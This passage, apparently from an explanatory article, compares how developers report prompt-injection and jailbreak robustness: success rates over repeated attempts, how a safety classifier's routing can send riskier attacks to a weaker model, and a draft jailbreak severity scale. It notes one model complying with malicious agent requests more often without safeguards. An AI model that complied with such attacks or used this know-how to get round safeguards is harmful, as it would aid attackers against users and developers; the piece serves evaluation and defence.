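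In both tests, attacks succeeded only when the older model answered. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered in the first test or the 2,826 it answered in the second. Based on the published totals, the stronger attacker seems to have succeeded on almost nine in ten of the requests that the older model answered.

The zeros suggest that Fable 5.1 is much more robust than its overall score indicates, but the classifier determined which requests it answered. Those requests may have been easier to resist, or may have come from only a few scenarios. An attacker faces the combined system, where an attempt that looks more dangerous can be more likely to succeed if it reaches a weaker model. This didn't happen on the shared benchmark, where Fable 5.1 was about equally robust with and without the switch. Anthropic says it is working on the interaction between the classifiers.

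### What different developers publish

OpenAI published its averages without the number of attempts. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99 percent against direct attacks and 97.13 percent against indirect ones, the kind described above. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that have priority over the user's own.

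The indirect figure corresponds to an average success rate of 2.87 percent per attempt. With that average, the success rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 2.87 percent to about 95 percent, depending on how evenly the successes are spread over the scenarios.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones succeeded in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a success rate similar to the indirect one rose from 3.1 percent at one attempt to 20.0 percent at 15. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in actual use.

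Results for Google's newest models are harder to compare. The AI security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only one known to have successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests the model is robust, but without success rates by number of attempts, it doesn't show how well the model would resist someone who keeps trying.

Of the three developers, Anthropic publishes the most detail on repeated attempts. Its system cards report results for fixed and trained attackers separately, and VentureBeat noted that the Opus 4.6 card also divided results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. Anthropic's newer *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. But when Anthropic tested agents without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any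 other model tested.

Detailed reporting can also reveal mistakes. Gray Swan found that some earlier results for Claude 5 models "without thinking" came from runs in which the models could think. The correction matters because thinking can change the results. In graphical interfaces, Shade's success rate per attempt on Opus 5 was 0.18 percent with thinking and 3.57 percent without.

For plain harmful requests, even Anthropic's card often reports only an average. One test comes close to repeated sampling of unchanged requests. In its programming tool, Anthropic ran each of 61 malicious requests ten times on Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. The model refused in 90.3 percent of the runs, leaving about 59 of 610 without a refusal. Those 59 could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59. Anthropic could use the existing runs to count how many requests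 got through at least once, though someone would still have to check those answers for harm.

### Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale

A jailbreak that works once in a thousand attempts may still be serious, but developers have no agreed way to rate it. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from 0 for findings of no concern to 4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

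- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different hacking tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

None of the four directly measures how often a jailbreak works or how many attempts it takes, but reliability counts indirectly. If a technique produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work, the score for capability gain goes down. Anthropic can also raise the final level when an output is severe enough, even if the technique is unreliable.

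Suppose one jailbreak produces a working attack program in half of attempts and another in one of every 1,000. If the attacker can test the programs automatically, the extra attempts take little human effort, and the two jailbreaks could get the same rating. If only an expert can recognise a working program, the less reliable jailbreak would probably rate lower. This distinction is sensible, but it leaves out that the less reliable jailbreak gives the company many more chances to notice the attacker and close the account.

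The card for Opus 5.5 says Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". That statement doesn't include how many attempts an attacker would need to get a dangerous answer. Anthropic could report the typical number next to the severity level, so that others could compare it with the limits on an account.
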